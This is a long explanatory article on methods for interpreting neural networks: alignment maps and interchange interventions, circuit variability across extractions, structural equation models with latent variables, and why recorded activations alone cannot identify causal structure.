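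Sutter and colleagues first compared no transformation, a linear map like the rotation in DAS, and a small invertible neural network on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the equality variables are no longer cleanly represented there. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The non-linear map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. The non-linear map failed on an algorithm that only stores the first object before computing the answer, with the IIA staying around 50%. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small to fit this algorithm.

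The next experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The tested algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the non-linear map, its IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models were untrained, so the map must have supplied the solution. Copying an input's activations into the same input would have exposed this, because the swap changes nothing under any invertible map, so the model would still give its wrong answer.

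The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed, while the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. A high score therefore reflected something the model had learned when the map was simple, but not when it had eight layers.

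### Four ways to respond

One response is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the lookup table, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables in linear subspaces. The circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama fit this assumption, since a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. However, there is evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear subspace captures. A linear map can also compute part of the solution itself, since IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy in the Pythia experiments. Linear maps also don't guarantee a unique answer. The XOR researchers assigned gates directly to neurons, without even a rotation, and still found several algorithms and placements.

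Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The Pythia results suggest that complexity is worth measuring, because simpler maps could reach a perfect score as the model learned. But researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a two-layer map with an IIA of 100% is better evidence than a rotation with 90%. They had the same debate about probes, small models trained to predict a variable from activations, and never settled it. A simpler precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, the original score is no evidence of a learned algorithm. For circuits, the equivalent proposal is to prefer the smallest one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in its experiments size did not single out one circuit.

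Testing on held-out inputs addresses the lookup table more directly. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, the IIA was low. The map had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would have missed the problem. Feucht and colleagues ran a harder test by copying activations between addition problems and questions about months. Success on such tests makes a lookup table unlikely, but several graphs might still pass. For example, units that hold a and b separately will behave like units that hold a + b, even on new numbers.

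Finally, researchers could accept several explanations for different purposes. Explanations of the same network need not conflict if they are at different levels of detail or concern different behaviours. But the XOR explanations concern the same behaviour at the same level, so this kind of pluralism does not reconcile them. On a more pragmatic view, any explanation is acceptable if it lets people predict and control the network. Any of the successful placements is good enough for somebody who only wants to change the output with swaps that have already worked. The explanations can still disagree outside the tested range, as "not U" and "V and not U" do when both neurons are false. Prediction is also too weak a standard if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because the algorithm and map for an untrained Pythia model correctly predict the results of swaps without describing anything the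 model has learned.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

The XOR experiments did not show how far the problem extends to language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found many different circuits for one task in Pythia models, but argue that these are versions of the same mechanism. In the task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D. The researchers grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control, which gave five conditions. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, 75 in all. They used the ACDC algorithm, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

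In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Word frequency therefore had a detectable effect, but it was small compared with the variation between repeated extractions.

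Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections found for only one condition, such as rare words, do something special for that condition. If so, they should help less with the others. The researchers started with a core of connections common to all five conditions and added those unique to one. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as on the condition itself, depending on the model. Circuits from one extraction also worked about as well on the test data from another.

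The core alone was less accurate than the full circuits, with only 14% of their accuracy in the largest model. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters. A researcher can therefore learn more by repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that usually appear than by interpreting a single circuit.

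Still, the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry mostly went the other way.

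They also swapped the whole residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, and IIA was at least 94% in the four larger models. This shows that the models represent the answer compatibly across bands, but two different computations could produce answers in the same format. Better evidence for a single mechanism is that 85–100% of the attention heads known to continue repeated sequences belonged to the common core.

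To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall memorised pairs after another. The circuits for the two cues differed in both structure and function. But the researchers' circuits do not distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so the tests could have missed differences there. If researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component during evaluation, and not just the selected connections, the core's measured accuracy rises by as much as 85 percentage points, which can hide how incomplete the core is.

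### When are two interpretations the same?

Calling two circuits "one mechanism" requires a standard for when two explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. By this definition, the two relabelled XOR formulas are one interpretation, because any network that implements one also implements the other. Graphs 1 and 2 of the adder are different interpretations, because a network can compute a + b without computing b + c.

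This definition still depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If every invertible map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that any suitable adder network implements both graphs, so the definition no longer distinguishes them. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that an unrestricted choice of maps makes interpretations uninformative.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva developed an algorithm, Congruity, to estimate whether two models share one. It doesn't require knowing what either interpretation is. Each round works as follows:

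1. Make variants of both models by altering components outside their circuits, which should leave their interpretations unchanged.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model. "Closer" means that a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other with less error.
3. Make the same comparison for the second model.

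Let n be the number of rounds and s the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each model is always closer to its own variant, s = 2n and the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, s = n and the score is 1, because activations alone do not distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva tested the algorithm on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Scores were high for transformers built from the same program. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Because the researchers knew which program each transformer was built from and varied the architectures, this is good evidence that the score can detect a difference in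 algorithm.

The evidence from real language models is harder to interpret. Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models use the same circuit for indirect object identification, while Pythia models share a different one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they used different algorithms. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high scores that Sun and Toneva could not explain. The method also needs a circuit to start from, so its results could depend on which of several equally good circuits a researcher chooses.

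Sun and Toneva also proved that similarity between activations limits how different two interpretations can be, and vice versa. The first guarantee is weak for very coarse interpretations, such as "the network outputs the right answer", because they have so many dissimilar implementations that comparing activations reveals little about them.

### Activations that no input produces

To distinguish "not U" from "V and not U", researchers would need a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Swapping activations often creates such combinations, and these can mislead researchers even if only one graph fits the results.

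In the earlier example, natural activations filled a disc, and a swap produced an activation outside it. Grant and colleagues proved that the same happens for almost any shape if researchers try enough combinations of coordinates. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which already contains every combination of its points' coordinates.

Besides Boundless DAS, they tested shifting activations by the average difference between two groups and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance they measured between natural activations. They note that other experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15, which could take activations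 much further from their usual range.

Unusual activations are sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, and an intervention adds a displacement v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

so the layer's result does not change. Similarly, if later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative, doubling its value makes no difference. Whether a displacement is harmless also depends on the claim. It might leave the final output unchanged but alter an intermediate layer, which would matter to somebody studying that layer.

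Other displacements switch on a normally inactive pathway. In the disc example, suppose a later unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5r), where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates. On the disc, h₁ + h₂ is never more than about 1.41r, so the unit is always zero. A swap that produces the point (r, r) raises the sum to 2r and the unit to 0.5r. If this unit pushes the output towards the answer the graph predicts, the experiment will appear to confirm the graph, even though the unit never contributes on ordinary inputs. The swap could also change the network's behaviour in a context that the experiment does not test.

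In 2023, Makelov and colleagues raised a related objection to DAS, showing that a swap can work by changing activations along directions that normally stay constant across inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the output. This reply supports a claim about what the swap does, but showing how the network normally computes its answer requires evidence that the same pathway is active without the swap.

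As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added term, the Counterfactual Latent loss, that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the loss reduced this displacement without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version applied only to the directions representing the graph's variables also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present the loss as a first step because it reduces all displacement without identifying which displacements are harmful.

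However, keeping activations close to natural ones would not rule out the rival explanations. In the adder, someone who wants the artificial pair (42, 17) to give 12 can translate it into activations very close to those for (1, 2, 9), an ordinary input that sums to 12.

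## How does a structural equation model with latent variables work?

Unlike interchange interventions, fitting a structural equation model (SEM) with latent variables requires only recorded data. The researcher supplies the graph and estimates the strengths of its arrows from correlations in the data. The method grew out of two older ones. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis, which explains correlations between test scores by a smaller number of unmeasured factors. Sewall Wright's path analysis, which he used on animal breeding data, predicts correlations from a diagram of causes and effects. In the 1970s the statistician Karl Jöreskog combined the two in a computer program called LISREL, short for "linear structural relations", whose Greek notation became more or less standard.

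### Two sets of equations

The measurement equations describe how latent variables affect their indicators:

x = Λₓξ + δ

y = Λ_yη + ε

The structural equations describe how the latent variables affect each other:

η = Bη + Γξ + ζ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξ (xi) | Latent variables whose causes lie outside the model |
| η (eta) | Latent variables that other latent variables in the model affect |
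| x, y | Indicators of ξ and indicators of η |
| Λₓ, Λ_y (lambda) | Loadings, one for each pair of an indicator and a latent variable |
| Γ (gamma) | Direct effects of the ξ variables on the η variables |
| B (beta) | Direct effects of the η variables on each other, with zeros on the diagonal because no variable affects itself directly |
| ζ (zeta) | Disturbances, meaning all other influences on η |
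| δ, ε (delta, epsilon) | Errors, meaning all other influences on the indicators |
| Φ, Ψ, Θ_δ, Θ_ε | The variances and covariances of ξ, ζ, δ and ε |

Subtracting each variable's average beforehand removes the constants from these equations. *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Pearl, 2012) lists the standard assumptions that disturbances and errors average zero, that disturbances are uncorrelated with ξ, and that errors are uncorrelated with both the latent variables and the disturbances. The researcher decides which entries of the matrices to estimate and which to fix, usually at zero.

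### From coefficients to covariances

Nobody has recorded ξ or η, so ordinary regression can't estimate their effects. Researchers work instead with the covariances of the indicators, which measure how far two variables rise and fall together. (If both variables have a variance of 1, their covariance is their correlation.) Any choice of coefficients implies a covariance for every pair of indicators. To find it, first solve the structural equations for η:

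η = D(Γξ + ζ), where D = (I − B)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the measurement equations gives

Cov(x, x) = ΛₓΦΛₓᵀ + Θ_δ

Cov(x, y) = ΛₓΦΓᵀDᵀΛ_yᵀ

Cov(y, y) = Λ_yD(ΓΦΓᵀ + Ψ)DᵀΛ_yᵀ + Θ_ε

Call the whole implied matrix Σ(θ), where θ lists all the free parameters, and call the observed covariance matrix S. A computer adjusts θ until the two are as close as possible. The usual measure of the mismatch comes from maximum likelihood:

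F(θ) = log|Σ(θ)| + tr(SΣ(θ)⁻¹) − log|S| − p

Here p is the number of indicators, the vertical bars stand for a determinant, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. F is zero if the matrices are identical and positive otherwise.

In a small model, Wright's path-tracing rule gives the same covariances without matrices. Chen and Pearl state the rule for variables with a variance of 1 in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*. To find the covariance of two variables, one multiplies the coefficients along each path between them, ignoring any path on which two arrowheads meet, and adds up the products.

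The data must also contain enough information to determine the model's free parameters. With p indicators, there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, so the model can't have more free parameters than that. This condition is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient.

### Three tests and a questionnaire

Suppose a group of students take three maths tests. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. The model has one latent variable, mathematical ability, which affects all three scores, and the errors are uncorrelated. Ability has no natural unit, so the researcher sets its variance to 1. The researcher then estimates three loadings and three error variances from the scores' three variances and three covariances.

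The only path between two tests runs through ability, so each correlation is a product of two loadings:

λ₁λ₂ = 0.56,  λ₁λ₃ = 0.48,  λ₂λ₃ = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves λ₁² on its own. The other loadings follow in the same way:

λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8

λ₂² = 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49, so λ₂ = 0.7

λ₃² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, so λ₃ = 0.6

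*Single Latent Variable Model* (Kenny, 2011) explains that a loading of this kind is the indicator's correlation with the latent variable. Ability therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in test 1, and error accounts for the other 36%.

Loadings of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would fit equally well. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2023) treats this as a matter of naming, since the latent variable could just as well be called mathematical inability. The problem would be more serious if ability had no effect on test 1 (λ₁ = 0), because two of the correlations would be zero and the third would give only the product λ₂λ₃. Infinitely many pairs of loadings have the same product, so the data could not determine λ₂ and λ₃, even though the model has six parameters and six pieces of data.

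Three indicators leave nothing over for testing the model, which reproduces almost any three correlations exactly. It can still fail in unusual cases. Correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are possible in real data, but they give λ₁² = 1.44 and so an error variance of −0.44, which makes no sense. A fourth test provides a proper check, because there are then ten pieces of data and eight parameters. If r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on, the model requires

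r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

since each side is the product of all four loadings. If tests 3 and 4 both relied heavily on geometry, r₃₄ would be too large and the first equality would fail.

Now go back to three tests and add a second latent variable, confidence in mathematics. Its only indicator is a questionnaire, which has a loading of 0.5 according to an earlier study. The questionnaire correlates with test 1 at 0.20. If φ is the correlation between ability and confidence, then

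0.8 × φ × 0.5 = 0.20, so φ = 0.5.

The latent variables are more strongly correlated than their indicators because both indicators are imperfect. The model also predicts that the questionnaire will correlate with test 2 at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175 and with test 3 at 0.15.

This result depends on the loading from the earlier study. The new data determine only that the product of φ and the questionnaire's loading is 0.25, so φ could be anything from 0.25 to 1. A model without the latent variable for confidence, in which ability affects the questionnaire directly with a loading of 0.25, gives the same correlations and fits just as well, so the data don't show that there are two latent variables.

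### Reversing the arrow

A correlation of 0.5 between ability and confidence has no direction. Suppose ability affects confidence:

confidence = 0.5 × ability + ζ, with Var(ζ) = 0.75.

The disturbance has a variance of 0.75 because confidence has a variance of 1 and ability accounts for 0.25 of it. Now suppose confidence affects ability:

ability = 0.5 × confidence + ζ′, with Var(ζ′) = 0.75.

Either way, the path between test 1 and the questionnaire has the coefficients 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.20. All the other correlations also agree, so F takes the same value for both models. A third model, in which good teaching raises both ability and confidence with coefficients of about 0.71, implies the same correlations too. The models disagree only about interventions:

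| Model | Correlation of test 1 and questionnaire | Change in questionnaire if ability rises by 1 | Change in test 1 if confidence rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability affects confidence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Confidence affects ability | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Teaching affects both | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A larger sample would not help, because it would only measure the same correlations more precisely.

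Equivalent models can also have very different coefficients. Cintron and Thoemmes, in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, give an example with three measured variables, X, M and Y. X correlates with M at 0.10 and with Y at 0.74, and M correlates with Y at 0.47. If X affects Y both directly and through M, the indirect effect is only 0.04. If the arrow between M and Y is reversed, X has an indirect effect of 0.65 on M through Y. Both models fit identically. Reviewers sometimes ask researchers to reverse an arrow and see which version has the larger indirect effect, but this can't show which version is true. These three variables have six equivalent models without hidden common causes, and allowing for such causes adds many more. Researchers can sometimes determine an arrow's direction if the disturbances aren't normally distributed,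 but they need information beyond the covariances to do so.

Reversing some arrows does change the fit. Chen and Pearl give a rule for linear models with normally distributed, uncorrelated disturbances. Two such models are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same *v-structures*, in which two unconnected variables both point to a third. Suppose a school sends encouraging letters to randomly chosen students, and the letters directly affect only confidence. If ability affects confidence, letters and ability both point to confidence, and the letters should be uncorrelated with test scores. If confidence affects ability instead, students who received letters should do better on the tests.

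The experiment works only if the letters have no other way of affecting the test scores. Bollen and Pearl discuss this problem with a study in which psychologists frustrate people by giving them a task at which they fail, then measure their aggression. The participants might act aggressively to please the experimenter, not because they are frustrated. If so, an SEM that includes the random assignment, two indicators of frustration and two of aggression would usually fit badly.

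### Where the causal content comes from

The causal content of an SEM comes from the assumptions the researcher makes before fitting it. Bollen and Pearl call a missing arrow a strong causal assumption and a drawn arrow a weak one. Assuming that two disturbances are uncorrelated is also strong, because it fixes their covariance at zero.

A model with four measured variables has 12 possible arrows and six possible correlations between disturbances. If the researcher allows all of them, the data determine none of the coefficients. If the researcher instead assumes a chain from the first variable to the fourth, nine arrows and all six correlations are set to zero. The data then determine the three remaining coefficients and can also contradict the chain, for example if the first and third variables are still correlated after adjusting for the second. A different choice of 12 zeros lets the data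 determine every remaining coefficient but leaves no way to test any of the zeros.

In the maths example, the zeros include the assumptions that no test score affects another and that the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose students filled in the questionnaire straight after test 1, and their mood that morning added 0.10 to the correlation between the two. Only the other 0.10 would come from the latent variables, and φ would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Data from test 1 and the questionnaire alone would not reveal the mistake, but adding tests 2 and 3 could, because their correlations with the questionnaire would be half as large as the model predicts.

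The most common test of fit is a chi-square test, which checks whether the difference between Σ(θ) and S is larger than chance would explain. If the sample is large enough and the statistical assumptions hold, a failure means at least one of the fixed values is wrong. It doesn't identify which one, and the wrong value may be irrelevant to the effect of interest. In a large model that is mostly correct, the test can also miss a single false assumption. Bollen and Pearl therefore recommend local tests, each of which checks one part of the model, such as one of the equalities between products of correlations.

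A good fit supports a causal claim only if the implications that passed the test depend on the assumptions behind that claim. Pearl illustrates this with an absurd model which claims that barometer readings cause rain and that the average age in Los Angeles is above three. The model is testable and will pass, but only because of the claim about age, so its fit doesn't support the claim about barometers.

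### The sceptics' case

Since Wright's time, critics have accused the method of confusing correlation with causation. Wright replied to one of them, Henry Niles, that he had never claimed to have a general formula for deducing causes. Path analysis combined correlations with what researchers already knew about causes. Where they knew little, they used it to work out the consequences of a hypothesis.

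In *As Others See Us* (1987), the statistician David Freedman examined a path model of education and social mobility in Scotland and the United States, and argued that path analysis neither derives a causal theory from data nor tests any major part of one. In *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997), he judged that the whole attempt to deduce causes from regression models "has not been successful". He thought the mathematics tends to hide the assumptions it depends on. A 1999 task force on statistics in psychology journals also concluded that complicated causal modelling software rarely produces results that anyone can interpret as causal effects.

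Bollen and Pearl answer that no method can derive a causal theory from non-experimental data alone, and that SEM researchers can test every testable implication of their assumptions. Pearl adds that if untested assumptions deprived a coefficient of causal meaning, no estimate from observational data could have any. These replies deal with the charge that the coefficients are meaningless, but are less effective against Freedman's complaint about hidden assumptions, because Bollen and Pearl make much the same complaint about ordinary practice. Both write that even experienced analysts are often unclear about their strong assumptions, and that researchers neglect plausible alternatives, local tests and replication. The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers can repair the practice by stating their assumptions openly.

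### From people to inputs

To fit an SEM to a neural network, a researcher would replace the sample of people with a sample of inputs and the test scores with activations:

| In a study of people | In a network | What the researcher must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of people | Sample of inputs | Which inputs represent the behaviour, and which positions in the text to record |
| Indicators, x and y | Activations at an earlier and a later layer | Which layers and units to include |
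| Latent variables, ξ and η | Features at those layers | How many features there are |
| Loadings, Λₓ and Λ_y | How strongly each activation depends on each feature | Which loadings are zero |
| Errors, δ and ε | The part of the activations that the features leave unexplained | Whether the errors of different units are correlated |
| Structural coefficients, Γ and B | Connections between features in a circuit | Which connections are absent |
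| Disturbances, ζ | Other influences on the later features | Whether they are uncorrelated with the earlier features |

The measurement equation looks much like the decoder of an SAE. The decoder's feature directions correspond to the columns of Λₓ, and the reconstruction error corresponds to δ. But an SAE computes its features from the activations, whereas an SEM treats latent variables as causes of their indicators. The similarity between the equations doesn't settle whether a network's features can play that causal role.

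The choice of inputs matters because loadings describe a population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about personality tests given to language models. Psychologists estimated the loadings of these tests from people's answers, so a model's score may not measure the same trait, or any trait. Here the models take the place of the people, and the models' answers are the indicators. When the indicators are activations, the same caution applies to different kinds of input. Loadings estimated from arithmetic prompts may be wrong for poetry, so a researcher would have to check whether they hold for both before comparing feature values between the two.

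The counting condition is hard to meet at this scale. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which give about 8.4 million variances and covariances. An SAE of ordinary width has four times as many features as dimensions, which means about 67 million loadings. Covariances can't determine that many unless the researcher fixes most of them at zero. SAEs rely instead on the assumption that few features are active at once, and it is a further question whether that assumption gives a unique solution.

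The structural equations also assume that effects are linear and, as Bollen and Pearl point out, the same for every member of the population. A single ReLU violates both assumptions, and attention causes a similar problem, since the influence of one position on another depends on the text. A coefficient would therefore depend on the sampled inputs, like the slope fitted to the toy network. The disturbances in a network aren't random, because they consist of whatever the model omits. That includes other features computed from the same input, which may well be correlated with the ones in the model.

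A network is easier to model than a group of students in one respect, because the order of its layers settles the direction of any arrow between features in different layers. Within a single pass, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, and features in the same layer cannot affect each other directly. Bollen and Pearl cite time order as one of the few causal assumptions that almost everybody accepts, and layer order is just as safe an assumption. But layer order doesn't show that an arrow exists. A feature at layer 10 and another at layer 20 may be correlated only because the network computes both from something at layer 5.

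## Can a model fitted to recorded activations tell causes from correlates?

The order of two layers shows which way any causal arrow between them must point, but not whether the arrow exists. Recorded activations may not be enough to establish that either, even when a network has only two features and one output.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose features A and B take the same value on every input, and the network computes its output as Y = 2A. B has no effect on Y. A researcher who has only recordings fits the equation

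Y = b_A·A + b_B·B.

Since A and B are equal, the right side is the same as (b_A + b_B)·A, so every pair of coefficients that sums to 2 fits perfectly. The fitted equations disagree about interventions. On an input where A and B are both 1, they predict:

| Fitted equation | Y after setting A to 0 | Y after setting B to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 2A | 0 | 2 |
| Y = A + B | 1 | 1 |
| Y = 2B | 2 | 0 |
| Y = 3A − B | −1 | 3 |

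Only the top row matches the network. More recordings would not help, because A and B would be equal in those too.

Regression methods often break such ties by favouring small coefficients, which has nothing to do with causes. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, so it selects Y = A + B, which is wrong about both features. The Lasso penalises their absolute values, which gives Y = 2A, Y = A + B and Y = 2B the same penalty and leaves them tied. If B's values were always twice A's, the Lasso would select the wrong feature, because Y = B has a smaller coefficient than Y = 2A. Rescaling the features beforehand removes this bias but brings back the tie.

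Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result. Take any function that fits the recordings and add a term that is zero on all of them, such as c(A − B):

Y = 2A + c(A − B).

This fits just as well, but on an input where A and B are both 1, setting B to zero gives Y = 2 + c. Since c can be any number, no statistic computed from the recordings can determine the size or even the sign of B's effect. The proof applies to any intervention that on average moves the activations in a direction along which the recorded activations never vary, unless the researcher can rule out the extra term in advance.

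Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but near-duplicates are easy to find in a transformer. The residual stream often makes the same information available at many layers, and a later component may read only one of the copies.

### When regression finds the true equation

Regression works if the two features differ on some input. Suppose one more input gives A = 1, B = 2 and Y = 2. Then b_A + 2b_B = 2. Since b_A + b_B = 2 as well, b_B = 0 and b_A = 2. One such recording is enough here because the network has no noise.

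The regression must also include every variable that directly affects Y. Suppose the recordings of (A, B, Y) are (1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 2), but the researcher leaves out A. The best-fitting line through the origin is then Y = 1.56B, although B has no effect on Y. Recording every unit in the preceding layer would avoid this problem in a simple layered network. The problem is harder to avoid with SAE features, because the reconstruction error may contain something that later layers use.

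Finally, the equation must have the right form. Suppose the network computes Y = A², and the recordings are:

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |

A linear regression without a constant gives Y = −0.47A + 1.29B. Its predictions for the last three rows are 0.82, 4.22 and 8.91, close to the true values, but its larger coefficient is on B, which has no effect on Y. If the researcher includes A² as a candidate feature, the only perfect fit is Y = A².

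A more flexible model could learn the right form without having it specified in advance, but flexibility doesn't solve the identification problem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues study structural causal models (SCMs) in which neural networks compute each variable from its parents. These models can represent any SCM with finitely many discrete variables, but for almost every true SCM, a neural model can reproduce the observational data perfectly and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. Xia and colleagues conclude that causal inference from such data requires assumptions about structure, such as a causal graph. Layer order is one such assumption, but it cannot show whether A or B causes Y if both come before Y.

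### Determinism and the faithfulness assumption

Many causal discovery methods, which try to infer a causal graph from data, use patterns of independence instead of coefficients. The PC algorithm, for example, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes the connection between two variables if they are independent given some set of the remaining variables, meaning that once the values in that set are known, neither of the two helps predict the other.

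Suppose X → A → Y is a causal chain in which X is a property of the input and A = f(X). For example, X could be a whole number from 1 to 4, and A could be 1 if X is above 2 and 0 otherwise. X determines A, so once X is known, A can't help to predict Y. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the connection between A and Y, although A causes Y. It also deletes the connection between X and Y, because X doesn't help to predict Y once A is known. This second deletion is correct, since X affects Y only through A. But Y now has no connections, even though it is correlated with both X and A.

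The algorithm relies on the *faithfulness assumption* that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the causal graph. (A circuit's faithfulness is a separate concept, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour.) In the chain, A and Y are independent given X only because f has no noise. Li, Dai and colleagues write in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that deterministic relations always violate the assumption. In a trained network, every activation is a deterministic function of the input.

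Li and colleagues propose searching for the graph with the fewest arrows that is consistent with the data. This works if every consistent graph with as few arrows as the true graph implies exactly the same independences. The three-variable chain fails this condition, because a graph in which X directly affects both A and Y also has two arrows, and the independence it implies, between A and Y given X, holds in the data. An exhaustive search is also too slow for large graphs, so Li and colleagues developed a faster method that searches exhaustively only around the deterministic variables. This method still assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

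Other researchers have removed deterministic variables from the graph or added tests to detect them. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several of these methods and finds that they narrow the answer only to a class of equivalent graphs. Removing every deterministic variable from a trained network would leave only the input.

Determinism causes trouble only for inferring a graph from recordings. Interventions on the network can still show what affects what.

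### Two proposed repairs

The online post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* argues that no graph over a network's activations can satisfy the faithfulness assumption. It points to two mathematical frameworks, factored space models and causal spaces, that might replace causal graphs.

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) want to describe detailed variables and summaries of them within one model. They give the example of a set of numbers, their average M, and a variable Z that equals M plus noise. Z depends on both the numbers and M, but the numbers don't help to predict Z once M is known, and M doesn't help once the numbers are known, because they determine it. Any causal graph of these variables either implies a false independence or misses a true one. Causal abstraction avoids the problem by keeping the detailed model and the summary in separate graphs.

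A *factored space* describes every possible outcome as a combination of independent choices, called factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no factors, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

Take the adder from earlier and suppose its inputs a, b and c are independent factors. Then:

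history of a + b = {a, b}

history of b + c = {b, c}

history of the output = {a, b, c}

Both partial sums come before the output, and neither comes before the other. They are not structurally independent, because both depend on b.

Conditioning changes histories. Once X is known in the chain, A is constant, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of Y. The framework therefore represents the independence that confused the PC algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. This rules out independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, if two coins are fair, the first toss is independent of whether the tosses differ, but that independence would disappear if the second coin had a 51% chance of heads.

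A factored space still can't show which variables a network uses. The histories in the adder would be the same whether the network computes a + b or b + c on the way to the output, because a quantity's history depends only on how it relates to the inputs. Two features that always agree also have the same history, so each counts as coming before the other. The theory covers only discrete variables, and ordinary text does not come divided into independent factors. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an interest but do not develop it.

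*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) defines a *causal space*, which starts with an ordinary probability distribution over a set of variables. For each group of variables and each way of setting their values, it adds a *causal kernel*, the distribution of the whole system after that intervention. The two axioms are that intervening on nothing leaves the original distribution unchanged, and that variables set by an intervention take the values they were set to.

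An SCM derives both the observed distribution and the effects of interventions from its equations. In a causal space, the kernels that specify the effects of interventions are part of the definition, as *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) also emphasises. A causal space for the two duplicate features would include a distribution in which A and B are always equal, a kernel in which setting A to zero makes Y zero, and another in which setting B to zero leaves Y unchanged. The distribution and both kernels are compatible, and no faithfulness assumption is necessary.

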